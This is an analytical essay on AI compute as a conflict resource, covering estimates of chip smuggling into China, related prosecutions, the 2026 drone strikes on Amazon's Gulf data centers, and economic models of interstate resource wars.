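Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) provides the most detailed estimate of the compute smuggled into China through 2025, the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

Epoch AI estimated the scale of chip smuggling into China in two ways. It first added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then discounted the total for false or exaggerated claims and scaled it up for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of vendors in China by the chips each might sell in a year and allowed for deals that bypass vendors, which gave a median of about 700,000.

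The detection rate is the weak point in estimates of total diverted compute. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of diverted compute has been detected. It considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible, and the estimated total is eight times as large at 10 percent as at 80 percent.

Other estimates are close but not independent. For 2024 alone, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the figure at about 140,000 chips. Its evidence included 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. The newsletter ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the resale half of Epoch AI's model also draws on CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the number of vendors, all three estimates are wrong in the same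 direction.

Customs data provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 95,000 chips at Megaspeed's average price. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a sixfold gap is large.

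The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that the firm's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 466,000 by the end of 2025. Smuggling during 2026 could account for some of the difference.

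### The prosecutions and the testimony

Known smuggling cases range from a few chips to large operations. In October 2025, a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to Epoch AI, the plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China. The next month, federal prosecutors charged four people in connection with 400 older Nvidia chips sent through a Florida front company, Janford Realtor. Prosecutors said the company had never dealt in real estate.

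The biggest case began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and others. They allege that the defendants steered $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia that passed most of them on to China. They say $510 million worth reached China in April and May of 2025. Press reports identify the front company as OBON, of Bangkok. In support of the allegation, Grunewald argues that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total. In Singapore, prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Aperia, an early Nvidia partner in the region, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty.

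Megaspeed is the most disputed case. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified substantially all of the chips. The 50,000 are mostly powerful recent models, so they count as about 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of cases. Without them, the documented total would fall to about 171,000. Epoch AI's median estimate would fall by less, because Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

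Nvidia had long denied that its chips were being smuggled. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). He said that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after learning that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into some of its chips. But Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating.

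The testimony confirms that smuggling happens, which was already hard to deny after the guilty pleas, but it does not narrow the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### What a thief still lacks

A thief needs only a buyer to profit from a stolen diamond, but running a stolen AI server takes 10 kilowatts or more, about as much as eight American homes use. The densest racks also need liquid cooling. A militia could run one server with a diesel generator, but to train a leading model it would need tens of thousands of chips in one place, fast links between them, and engineers to replace the parts that fail every day.

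Chinese companies already have most of this, so for them the fraction *f* is close to one. Nvidia's basic software is free to download. Repairs are harder to get because smuggled chips come without a warranty, but Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen repair banned Nvidia chips, one of which handles up to 500 a month. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, identifies universities as one likely route by which restricted chips reach Chinese users, and a university already has engineers and a power supply.

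Governments can also try to make loot less valuable. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some way to verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, company statements or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The signal method works because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. A trusted server in Singapore sends a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Guangzhou, some 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler cannot shorten that delay, so a distant chip can pass for a near one only if someone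 extracts its key.

How much this would lower the value of a smuggled server depends on what follows a failed check. Suppose a server costs $270,000 and resells in China for $400,000, a markup within the range Epoch AI reports. The smuggler has $130,000 to cover freight, bribes and risk. Now suppose buyers see a one-in-three chance of losing updates and repairs because of a failed check, and that this loss would halve the server's worth to them. They would pay a sixth less, about $333,000, and the smuggler's margin would fall by about half, to $63,000. If a failed check only triggers a report to the government, the server keeps working and its price may hardly change. The main effect would then be on the front company, which might get caught before its next order instead of years later.

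The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements potentially infeasible in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him they could meet them, though never in writing. Tim Scott has now signaled support for adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

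### Coltan, the lootable end of the chain

Coltan, a raw material at the start of the AI supply chain, fits Ross's definition better than anything later in the chain. This ore of the metal tantalum lies close to the surface in eastern Congo, where people dig it with shovels, wash it in streams and carry it out in sacks. Chipmakers use thin layers of tantalum to keep copper wiring from contaminating silicon, and server boards carry tantalum capacitors. At the price in the table, a 50-kilogram sack of coltan is worth $3,000, a tenth of what one AI card costs, but armed men can tax thousands of sacks.

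In 2024 the rebel movement M23 took the mining area of Rubaya, which supplies around 15 percent of the world's tantalum. UN investigators found that M23 charged about $7 on each kilogram of coltan, which would bring in about $840,000 a month on the 120 tonnes they estimated was leaving for Rwanda. They also reported that thousands of Rwandan soldiers were fighting alongside M23, which Rwanda denied. This is the closest case in the supply chain to an interstate war over loot, though Rwanda's security grievances and the region's ethnic conflicts both predate M23's control of Rubaya.

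How armed groups loot a mineral depends on how easily it can be hidden. In *On the Origins of the State* (2020), Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra studied what armed groups in eastern Congo did when mineral prices rose. When coltan became more valuable in 2000, they settled at the mines, taxed the output and offered protection, because miners could not easily hide the bulky ore. When the price of gold rose, they settled instead in the villages where miners spent their money, because a miner can hide gold in a pocket. In both cases, lootable wealth produced something like a local government, though a predatory one, which supports Snyder's emphasis on institutions.

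Attempts to reduce demand for looted resources have a mixed record. In 2010 the United States required listed companies to report whether their tantalum, tin, tungsten or gold came from the Congo region, and many buyers then avoided the region. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim found in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017) that armed groups then looted civilians more often and moved their fighting toward gold, which the policy had barely affected. The looting has no parallel in chip smuggling, but smugglers can also move their operations, which is why the November rule names five countries.

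### Smuggling without gunmen

The people in Epoch AI's list of chip-smuggling cases are company executives, brokers and a college student, and prosecutors mostly accuse them of lying on paperwork. None of the cases involves an armed group, and there is no public record of anyone being killed in a fight over smuggled AI chips. Rebels loot for cash and need territory to do it, but buyers of smuggled chips already have cash and pay above the market price to get computing power. In Snyder's terms, the US government tried a joint arrangement in December 2025, when it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China on condition that it receive a 25 percent cut. By Grunewald's estimate, only about 40,000 of the chips had entered mainland China by November 2026, partly because Beijing discouraged the purchases.

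The friction so far has been legal and diplomatic. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries which tolerate evasion of its new rule may face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status under US export controls. Smuggling could still indirectly make armed conflict more likely. Fearon argues that states can fail to reach a bargain when they misjudge each other's strength, and smuggling makes China's computing power harder to estimate. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal and domestic sources at the end of 2025. Adding the low and high estimates of smuggling gives totals of roughly 1.5 million and 2.8 million, so an American official estimating China's computing power could be wrong by a factor of nearly two.

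## Resources that can be blocked or destroyed

An armed group that cannot sell a resource may still be able to stop others from selling it. Michael Ross calls a resource obstructable if a few people with light weapons can block its transport. Oil from an inland field is easy to obstruct because it reaches the coast through hundreds of kilometers of pipe, and a hole anywhere stops the flow. Oil from an offshore well is hard to obstruct because a tanker can load it at sea, out of reach of rebels without a navy. Diamonds are also hard to obstruct, since smugglers can fly them out from a dirt airstrip or walk them across a border. Lootable goods therefore tend to be hard to obstruct, while piped oil is hard to loot but easy to obstruct.

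### Colombia's pipelines

Ross's main example is Colombia, where rebels bombed oil pipelines 98 times in 2000. They also extorted about $140 million a year. Ross credits this money with reviving the National Liberation Army (ELN), a guerrilla group that grew from fewer than 40 members to at least 3,000.

The extortion depends on quick repairs. A crew can mend a pipe in days, so one bombing costs an oil company fairly little, but the threat of another next week gives it a reason to pay. The ELN also needs the oil to keep flowing, because companies won't pay to protect a pipeline that no longer works.

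Income of this kind should make wars longer. Suppose again that the government earns $10 million a month and the rebels earn $4 million. If the rebels extort $1 million a month from a pipeline company, and the company pays the government that much less, the government's lead shrinks from $6 million to $4 million. The rebels hold no oil field, so the government cannot end their income by retaking one. A movement that would otherwise have run out of money can fight on for years, and its leaders stand to lose this income if they make peace.

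Colombia supports the argument that oil can prolong a conflict, but not that it starts one, since the ELN took up arms in 1964, two decades before the main pipeline opened. Kidnapping also brought in money, so oil may not fully explain the group's growth. Defenses can also reduce attacks. The US Government Accountability Office (2005) found that attacks on the main pipeline fell from 170 in 2001 to 17 in 2004, after the United States spent about $99 million on equipping and training Colombian troops to guard it.

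### From rebels to states

Ross wrote about rebels who block a road or a pipeline. Applying his idea to AI compute stretches it, because the likely attackers are states and the likely targets include production sites.

One precedent among states is the 2012 fighting between Sudan and South Sudan, which was partly over oil exports that Sudan could block. South Sudan has no coast and exports its oil by pipeline through Sudan. The two countries quarreled over transit fees, and Sudan began taking some of the oil. In January 2012, South Sudan shut its wells, although they supplied about 98 percent of its government's revenue. The two armies fought over the oil town of Heglig that April, and exports did not resume until 2013. The border had also been in dispute before the shutdown.

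The concept is harder to apply when attackers have missiles rather than light weapons, because a state with missiles can hit almost any fixed site within range. Ease of attack then no longer distinguishes one resource from another. A better measure is how much of the supply an attack stops and how long the owner or a competitor takes to replace it.

### The 2019 attack on Saudi oil

On September 14, 2019, drones and missiles hit two Saudi oil processing facilities and disrupted nearly half of the country's production. CSIS notes that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, claimed responsibility. The United States blamed Iran, which denied it. The larger plant, Abqaiq, removes gas and impurities from the crude of several fields, so damage to a few towers there could interrupt the flow of oil from undamaged wells.

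The attack removed about 5.7 million barrels a day, roughly 5 percent of the world's supply, and the oil price rose about 15 percent on the next trading day. Other producers could not have replaced the lost oil. By the International Energy Agency's estimates, spare capacity outside Saudi Arabia was a little under 1 million barrels a day, about a sixth of the loss. But Saudi Arabia had about 188 million barrels in storage, enough to cover the missing output for 33 days, and the state oil company, Aramco, restored production in 11 days. By early October the price had returned to its level before the attack.

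Customers therefore lost very little, even though the attackers hit one of the most important oil plants in the world. They might have lost much more if the attackers had come back every week, as the ELN did.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, organizes its data centers into "regions". Each region contains several "availability zones", groups of data centers with separate power supplies, so that a failure in one zone should leave the others running. AWS has three zones in the United Arab Emirates and three in Bahrain.

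In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, Amazon reported that "objects" had struck a data center in the Emirates and started a fire. The technology news site 404 Media reported that Amazon did not at first confirm that an Iranian attack had caused the outage. By March 3, Amazon had acknowledged that drones had "directly struck" two of its Emirati facilities and that another drone had landed near a site in Bahrain and caused damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, reports that banks and payment platforms lost digital services.

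Amazon's estimates of the repair time kept growing. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, a page that collects the company's status notices, shows that Amazon first described the Bahraini damage as a local power problem that would take many hours to fix. A few notices later, it expected the repair to take at least a day. On April 30 it expected several months, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). By then Amazon had lost a second zone in Bahrain, which took down its whole Bahrain region. Amazon attributes the disruption in Bahrain to "the ongoing conflict", but does not name a particular strike in its notices as the cause of the April loss.

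On September 15, Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had kept only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three Emirati zones, Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. Most customers had already moved elsewhere. Amazon continues to work on the other two Emirati zones, one of which was still running normally in early March.

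Some headlines went further. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) implies that the buildings can't be used again, and *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, reports that Amazon said the strikes destroyed the infrastructure. Amazon's notices are about data and the computing resources that customers had set up. In them, the company promises replacement equipment in the Emirates and further news on Bahrain in early 2027. Sentivel still listed both regions as out of service on November 18.

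Iran's Revolutionary Guards also said on July 21 that they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. Neither Amazon nor the American or Bahraini government confirmed the claim, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so the lack of a new outage doesn't show whether the attack happened. Amazon's September account of the damage in Bahrain mentions March and April but not July, which counts somewhat against the claim.

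Iran's reasons are clearer for the later threats than for the first strikes. Press TV presents the March attacks as retaliation for American and Israeli aggression, which could explain strikes on the Gulf in general but doesn't explain why Iran fired at Amazon. In Bahrain, where the drone only landed nearby, Amazon may not have been the target. In April the Revolutionary Guards threatened Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and other American companies, accusing them of supporting military operations against Iran.

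The strikes are good evidence that data centers can become targets in a war that starts for reasons other than compute. The sites Iran struck hosted ordinary cloud services, such as databases and websites, and Iran also fired at refineries and military bases. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, an AI data center under construction in Abu Dhabi. That threat comes closer to a conflict about AI, but the site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

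Amazon's data centers also took far longer to repair than the Saudi oil plants, which were running again in eleven days. Data centers are not necessarily more fragile, since Aramco made its repairs after a single attack, while Amazon was working in a war that flared up again in July. The lasting difference is that customers can replace lost crude with other crude of the same grade, but a company that loses the only copy of its records cannot replace them.

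### Investment in the Gulf

The attacks have not driven AI investors out of the Gulf, but they seem to have made some hesitate. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, OpenAI has still not signed a lease at the giant Emirati campus that includes Stargate UAE, more than a year after the announcement that it would take a fifth of the capacity. The war may not be the only reason for the delay.

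Construction continues all the same. As of late October, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still due to start up in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Amazon plans to open its first Saudi region in December and to offer up to 50 megawatts of AI capacity there by 2028 with the Saudi company Humain, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). That commitment is modest compared with Amazon's planned worldwide infrastructure spending for 2026, which Haranas (2026) puts at $220 billion in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

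Speakers at a forum in June predicted that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the region, Combs (2026) reported for an Abu Dhabi newspaper in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*. They have been right so far, but decisions about sites where construction hasn't begun will be a better test, because companies often finish buildings they would no longer start.

### Stopping a site without hitting it

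A fab or a data center can also go down because something it depends on stops arriving. The record of such interruptions is mixed.

| Interruption | Direct effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut in Yokkaichi, Japan, 2019 | Memory fabs lost power for 13 minutes | About a month to return to normal |
| Winter storm in Austin, Texas, 2021 | A Samsung fab lost power for several days | More than a month to return to normal |
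| Drought in Taiwan, 2021 | The government cut the water supply to fabs | Fabs kept running |
| Blockade of Qatar by its neighbors, 2017 | Qatar shut its helium plants for about three weeks | Fabs kept running |
| Russian invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Firms that made about half the world's chip-grade neon stopped work | Fabs kept running |
| Cable breaks in the Red Sea, 2024 | Roughly a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East suffered (CSIS) | Operators rerouted traffic; repairs took months |

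Fabs can withstand a slow shortage much better than a sudden one. A power cut can ruin wafers that are partway through months of processing and force the fab to clean and recalibrate its machines. At Yokkaichi, recovery took roughly three thousand times as long as the power cut. Shortages of water and gases come with more warning. During the drought, Taiwanese fabs trucked in water, while the government stopped irrigating farmland to save more for industry and households. After the invasion of Ukraine, chipmakers drew on stocks of neon, recycled more of it and found other suppliers.

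Taiwan's chip fabs depend on shipping mainly for fuel. Finished AI chips are valuable enough to export by air, but more than 40 percent of Taiwan's electricity comes from natural gas. Nearly all of that gas arrives by tanker, and the island stores only enough for about eleven days. A blockade could therefore make a chip shortage sudden rather than gradual.

The 2026 war partly tested whether disrupted supplies would stop chip production from growing. Qatar normally supplies about a third of the world's helium, which fabs use to cool wafers, and close to a third of Taiwan's liquefied gas. Both have to pass Iran's coast, and the Modern War Institute notes that the war disrupted energy production in the region. Even so, Broadcom's chip shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026. Chips ship 16 weeks after fabrication, so fabs must have made most of them between March and June, during the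 war's first months. Any shortage did not stop the growth, though production might have grown faster without the war.

Data centers tolerate a power cut better than fabs do because most have batteries and diesel generators. In July 2024, about 60 data centers in northern Virginia switched to backup power at once after a fault on a power line, and their customers hardly noticed. Backup power did not help Amazon in the Emirates, because firefighters shut down the generators along with the grid supply. AI sites also need so much electricity that they strain the grid they rely on. The full Emirati campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Data centers also depend on water for cooling, and some of the larger ones use up to 5 million gallons a day, according to the Modern War Institute.

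Undersea cables are compute's closest equivalent to a pipeline in Ross's original sense. A data center can train a model for weeks without sending much data abroad, but it cannot serve foreign customers without a connection. That matters for the Emirates because the head of G42, the Emirati company leading the campus project, wants to export AI services. CSIS notes that many of the cables between Asia and Europe run close together through the Bab al-Mandab Strait, off Yemen. The Houthis denied cutting the Red Sea cables in 2024, and a dragging anchor can do the same damage, so a victim may never learn whether anyone attacked it. Cables differ from pipelines in that data can usually take another route, though more slowly.

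### Useless to seize, still worth destroying

An attacker who destroys a site does not need to know how to run it. Let *V* be what the site is worth to its owner, *s* the fraction of that value that a captor could use, and *w* what each dollar of the owner's loss is worth to the attacker. The attacker gains (*s* + *w*)*V* minus the cost of an invasion by capturing the site, and *wV* minus the cost of a strike by destroying it.

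Suppose an oil field and a data center are each worth $10 billion. A captor could use 80 percent of the oil field's value but only 5 percent of the data center's, and every dollar the owner loses is worth 10 cents to the attacker. If an invasion costs $5 billion, the attacker gains $4 billion by taking the oil field but loses $3.5 billion by taking the data center. Destroying either one is worth $1 billion, less the price of some drones. These numbers are invented, but they show why a long supply chain, or an owner who can switch off the software from abroad, protects a site from capture but not from a missile.

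The Modern War Institute is less ready to rule out capture. It suggests that new data centers in southern Taiwan could give China a reason to seize that part of the island and keep the equipment intact, and that Russia might one day seize data centers in northern Europe. A captor would at least get the chips, which it could remove or, if the power stayed on, run on site. But the value of a few buildings seems small compared with the cost of an invasion, so they are more likely to influence where an army goes than whether it invades. Taiwan could lower *s* further by disabling its fabs before an invader reached them.

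An attacker gains less from destroying a supply that it also relies on. Iran, under American sanctions, was not an Amazon customer and lost nothing when the servers burned. China depends on Taiwan's fabs, so its gain from destroying them, *w*, would be small or even negative. That gain could become large if a government came to believe that its rival was about to take a decisive lead in AI.

In Fearon's model, the threat of cheap damage gives an attacker bargaining power. But the threat loses its force once the attacker carries it out, unless the target is repaired. The ELN could bomb the same pipeline every few days because crews kept fixing it, whereas Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain has been offline since April, which leaves Iran little to threaten there. Stargate UAE is a more useful bargaining tool for Iran because Iran has threatened it but not hit it.

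### Redundancy and dispersal

Owners can reduce an attacker's gain by keeping spare capacity or spreading capacity across sites. This worked at first in Bahrain, where Amazon moved most services to the other zones after one lost power in March. Amazon also advised customers to copy their data abroad, and most had done so by the time a second zone failed in April. The customers who permanently lost data had kept their only copy in the region.

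Redundancy protects less when the same event can hit several sites. If each of two zones has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year and the failures are independent, both will fail in only 0.25 percent of years. But the 5 percent could instead come from a 10 percent chance of war each year, during which each zone independently has a 50 percent chance of failing. Each zone would be as reliable as before, but both would fail in 2.5 percent of years, ten times as often. Amazon gave a similar explanation for Bahrain, saying that the damage spread across several zones and went beyond what the system was designed to withstand.

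The Emirates are now trying dispersal on a larger scale. The original plan put 5 gigawatts on a single 26-square-kilometer campus. The government will probably spread most of that across the country instead, according to officials and executives quoted in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, would stay where it is, with added protection. Officials are also considering underground halls, air defenses and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 says only that work is going ahead as planned and that it continuously reviews the details.

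Spreading out the campus would limit the damage from any one strike, but it would also give the air defenses more places to cover, and the new sites could still depend on the same national grid. All of them would remain within range of Iran. Moving work to another continent avoids that problem, and it saved most of Amazon's customers. They ran websites and databases on ordinary servers, which Amazon had available in Europe, Asia and the United States. A company that lost a cluster of 100,000 chips for training AI models would find it much harder to rent replacements while demand for chips exceeds supply.

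## Resources tied to a place

Amazon could not move its buildings out of the Gulf, although its customers could move their work. Oil companies have even less choice, because they can extract oil only where it is found. Oil in the ground is an extreme case of a resource tied to a place, since control of the land brings control of the oil.

Being fixed in place is different from being concentrated. Gold in a bank vault is concentrated but movable, while farmland is spread out but fixed. When Iraq occupied Kuwait in 1990, its troops trucked the central bank's gold to Baghdad, but Iraq could keep the oil fields only as long as it held Kuwait.

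Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler argued that rebels tend to live off raw materials because extraction is tied to a place. As Michael Ross summarized their reasoning in 2004, a manufacturer can move or close a factory that rebels threaten, but a mining company has to stay with the ore and pay them. How much a company will pay depends on what it could earn elsewhere. Suppose a mine and a factory each earn $10 million a year. The mining company would earn nothing elsewhere, so it would rather hand over most of the $10 million than leave. If the factory could earn $9 million in another town, after moving costs, its owner would pay at most $1 million.

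By this reasoning, manufacturers can escape extortion only to the extent that they can relocate. A clothing workshop can reopen in another city within weeks, but a company with a leading chip plant cannot move that quickly, so for several years it is about as vulnerable to extortion as the mining company.

### A model of wars between neighbors

In *The geography of interstate resource wars*, Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015) modeled how fixed resources affect states. Their model starts from the fact that a war between neighbors may move the border, and an oil field then belongs to whoever holds the ground above it.

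Let *x* be the value of the resources that country A expects a war to transfer to it from country B. If A expects to lose more than it gains, *x* is negative. Let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be what each country gets from fighting apart from the resources. These payoffs are usually negative, because war costs lives and money, but a leader who expects a war to bring popularity may see a positive one. Compared with peace, war is worth *x* + *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and *c*<sub>B</sub> − *x* to B. Either country can start a war alone, so peace holds only if neither expects to gain from one:

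*c*<sub>B</sub> ≤ *x* ≤ −*c*<sub>A</sub>

If both payoffs are −3, peace holds when *x* is between −3 and 3. At *x* = 2, A would gain oil worth 2 but lose 3 by fighting, so it doesn't attack. It does attack at *x* = 4, where it has a net gain of 1.

Distance from the border matters because it affects *x*. Suppose B has an oil field worth 10 and A has none. If the field lies just across the border, A might have a 40 percent chance of holding it when the war ends. Then *x* is 4, and A attacks. If the field lies deep inside B, the chance might be 5 percent, so *x* is only 0.5 and A does not attack.

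If A and B each have a field worth 10 just inside their shared border, and each has a 40 percent chance of taking the other's, A expects to win 4 and lose 4. *x* is then zero and neither side attacks, although there is twice as much oil to fight over as when only B had a field. If A's field is far inland instead, A expects to lose only 0.5, *x* rises to 3.5, and A attacks. In this model, war comes from asymmetry, where one country has much to gain and little to lose.

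The model does not let a country buy off an attacker. At *x* = 4, war is worth 1 to A and −7 to B, so both would do better than in war if B paid A between 1 and 7 not to attack. Caselli and colleagues assume that such bargaining has failed, perhaps for the reasons Fearon gives. The model therefore helps identify which neighbors would fight if talks broke down, but it cannot explain why they break down.

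### Oil near borders

Caselli and colleagues tested the model by comparing the distance of oil fields from the borders between pairs of countries with the record of conflict since World War II. When only one country in a pair has oil and the oil is very near the border, conflict is more than three times as likely as in a pair with no oil. If that oil is far from the border, it adds no significant risk. This counts against the idea that oil states simply have more aggressive governments, since that would not explain why distance matters.

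A possible weakness of the test is that states may have drawn borders with oil in mind. Meierding (2020), in *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, notes that British troops seized Mosul province, now part of Iraq near the Turkish border, at the end of World War I to secure its oil. If many borders have a similar history, oil near a border could be a result of past conflicts rather than a cause of new ones. Caselli and colleagues checked whether border placement could explain their result, and the result remained.

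Nearness may also stand in for whether more than one state can claim a place. Kikuta (2026), in *Claimability in International Relations*, mapped the areas that more than one state could claim under the norms in force since 1945. They include land that a state has lost since World War II, land where its ethnic kin live without political representation in a neighboring country, and seas where one country's continental shelf overlaps another's waters. Kikuta then looked at what happened after oil companies discovered giant fields. The number of exploratory wells depends on politics and investment, but whether a given number of wells turns up a giant field is largely luck, so the discoveries are something like a natural experiment.

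A discovery in an area that both neighbors could claim raised the yearly chance of a military conflict between them by 11.69 percentage points. That is a large increase, because neighboring pairs have such a conflict in only about 4.6 percent of yearly observations. Discoveries elsewhere had no comparable effect. Rival claims are common near borders, so some of the effect that Caselli and colleagues attribute to distance may come from these claims.

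Kikuta also found that discoveries in contested areas raised the countries' military capabilities but not their fuel production or government revenue. States were apparently arming over oil they were not yet selling. The oil's fixed location could also explain why production did not rise, since companies hesitate to build an expensive platform where a rival navy could shell it.

Meierding denies that states go to war to get oil. She counts 180 conflicts between 1912 and 2010 over territory that contained, or was thought to contain, oil or gas. In about 20 of these, the countries fought over the oil itself, but the clashes were brief and never escalated. In World War II, Germany advanced into the Caucasus and Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies to get oil, but both countries were already at war and needed the fuel to keep fighting. She argues that conquered oil is a poor investment because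 the fighting may wreck the wells, occupation is expensive, other states respond with sanctions or force, and foreign companies, which many producers rely on, leave.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kikuta's data include threats and shows of force as well as wars. The number of incidents can therefore rise a great deal without any war of conquest.

### Iraq and Kuwait in 1990

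Iraq's invasion of Kuwait seems to fit the model best. Iraq owed an estimated $80 billion after its eight-year war with Iran, and its oil revenue in 1989 was $13.3 billion, about half the prewar level. Kuwait refused to cancel $8 billion of the debt or to give Iraq another $10 billion. It also pumped more than its OPEC quota, which lowered the price both countries got for their oil.

The Rumaila oil field straddles the border between Iraq and Kuwait, and Iraq accused Kuwait of stealing $2.4 billion worth of oil from it. In a shared field, the rock stays in place but the oil flows toward whichever well is pumping, so each country can drain the other's share without crossing the border.

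*The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (Chardell, 2023) describes two Iraqi plans. One was to take two Kuwaiti islands and advance no more than 30 to 50 kilometers past the border, and the other was to take the whole country. The smaller plan closely resembles the war in the model, in which a country moves the border a little and keeps the resources under the land it gains. It was the more likely plan until late July 1990, when Saddam Hussein decided that holding all of Kuwait would give him more leverage to deter the United States and Israel.

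Chardell uses captured Iraqi records to argue that seizing oil was not Saddam's main purpose. As the Soviet Union declined, Saddam came to believe that the United States and Israel were plotting to bring down his government, and that Kuwait was overproducing oil on their behalf. Meierding similarly argues that Saddam wanted to limit Kuwait's output and escape the economic crisis, but that his larger motive was fear of the United States.

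Some of this evidence comes from what Saddam told visitors after the invasion, when he had reason to present it as self-defense. But Israeli military intelligence also judged that he really believed in the plot, and the CIA's deputy director thought he expected an Israeli attack. Oil is still part of the explanation, because the damage Saddam feared was partly a loss of oil income, and he responded by conquering the neighbor he blamed for it. In the model, fear of a plot raises *c*<sub>A</sub> by making war look less bad compared with peace. If *c*<sub>A</sub> rises from −3 to −1, A will attack for oil worth 2, which it would not have done before.

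Iraq did not profit from the conquest. Four days after the invasion, the UN Security Council banned purchases of oil from Iraq and Kuwait. Western governments froze Kuwait's large foreign investments so that Iraq could not claim them, and the exiled Kuwaiti government lived on the income. When a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in 1991, the retreating troops set fire to more than 600 wells. Nevertheless, by 1993 Kuwait was pumping as much oil as before the war, because most of it was still underground. If a chip fab burned down, no comparable resource would remain on the site.

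### How firmly each part of compute is fixed

| What | What keeps it in place | Time to get similar capacity elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Oil field or ore deposit | Geology | None unless someone finds another deposit |
| Leading-edge fab | Skilled workers, suppliers, finely tuned machines | Four to five years, judging by TSMC in Arizona |
| Data center building | Power supply, permits, cable links | Four months to several years |
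| AI chips in racks | Little besides their weight and need for power | Days to weeks |

Nothing in nature ties a fab to Taiwan, but TSMC took about four and a half years to go from announcing its first Arizona fab, in May 2020, to making chips there in volume. In 2023 it postponed the start because it could not find enough skilled workers, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. The machines are also hard to move. An ASML extreme ultraviolet lithography machine weighs about 180 tonnes and fills 40 freight containers. After the machines are installed, preparing the production lines can take up to a year, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install*. Engineers have to transfer and check a process that, for the most advanced chips, has more than 1,000 steps.

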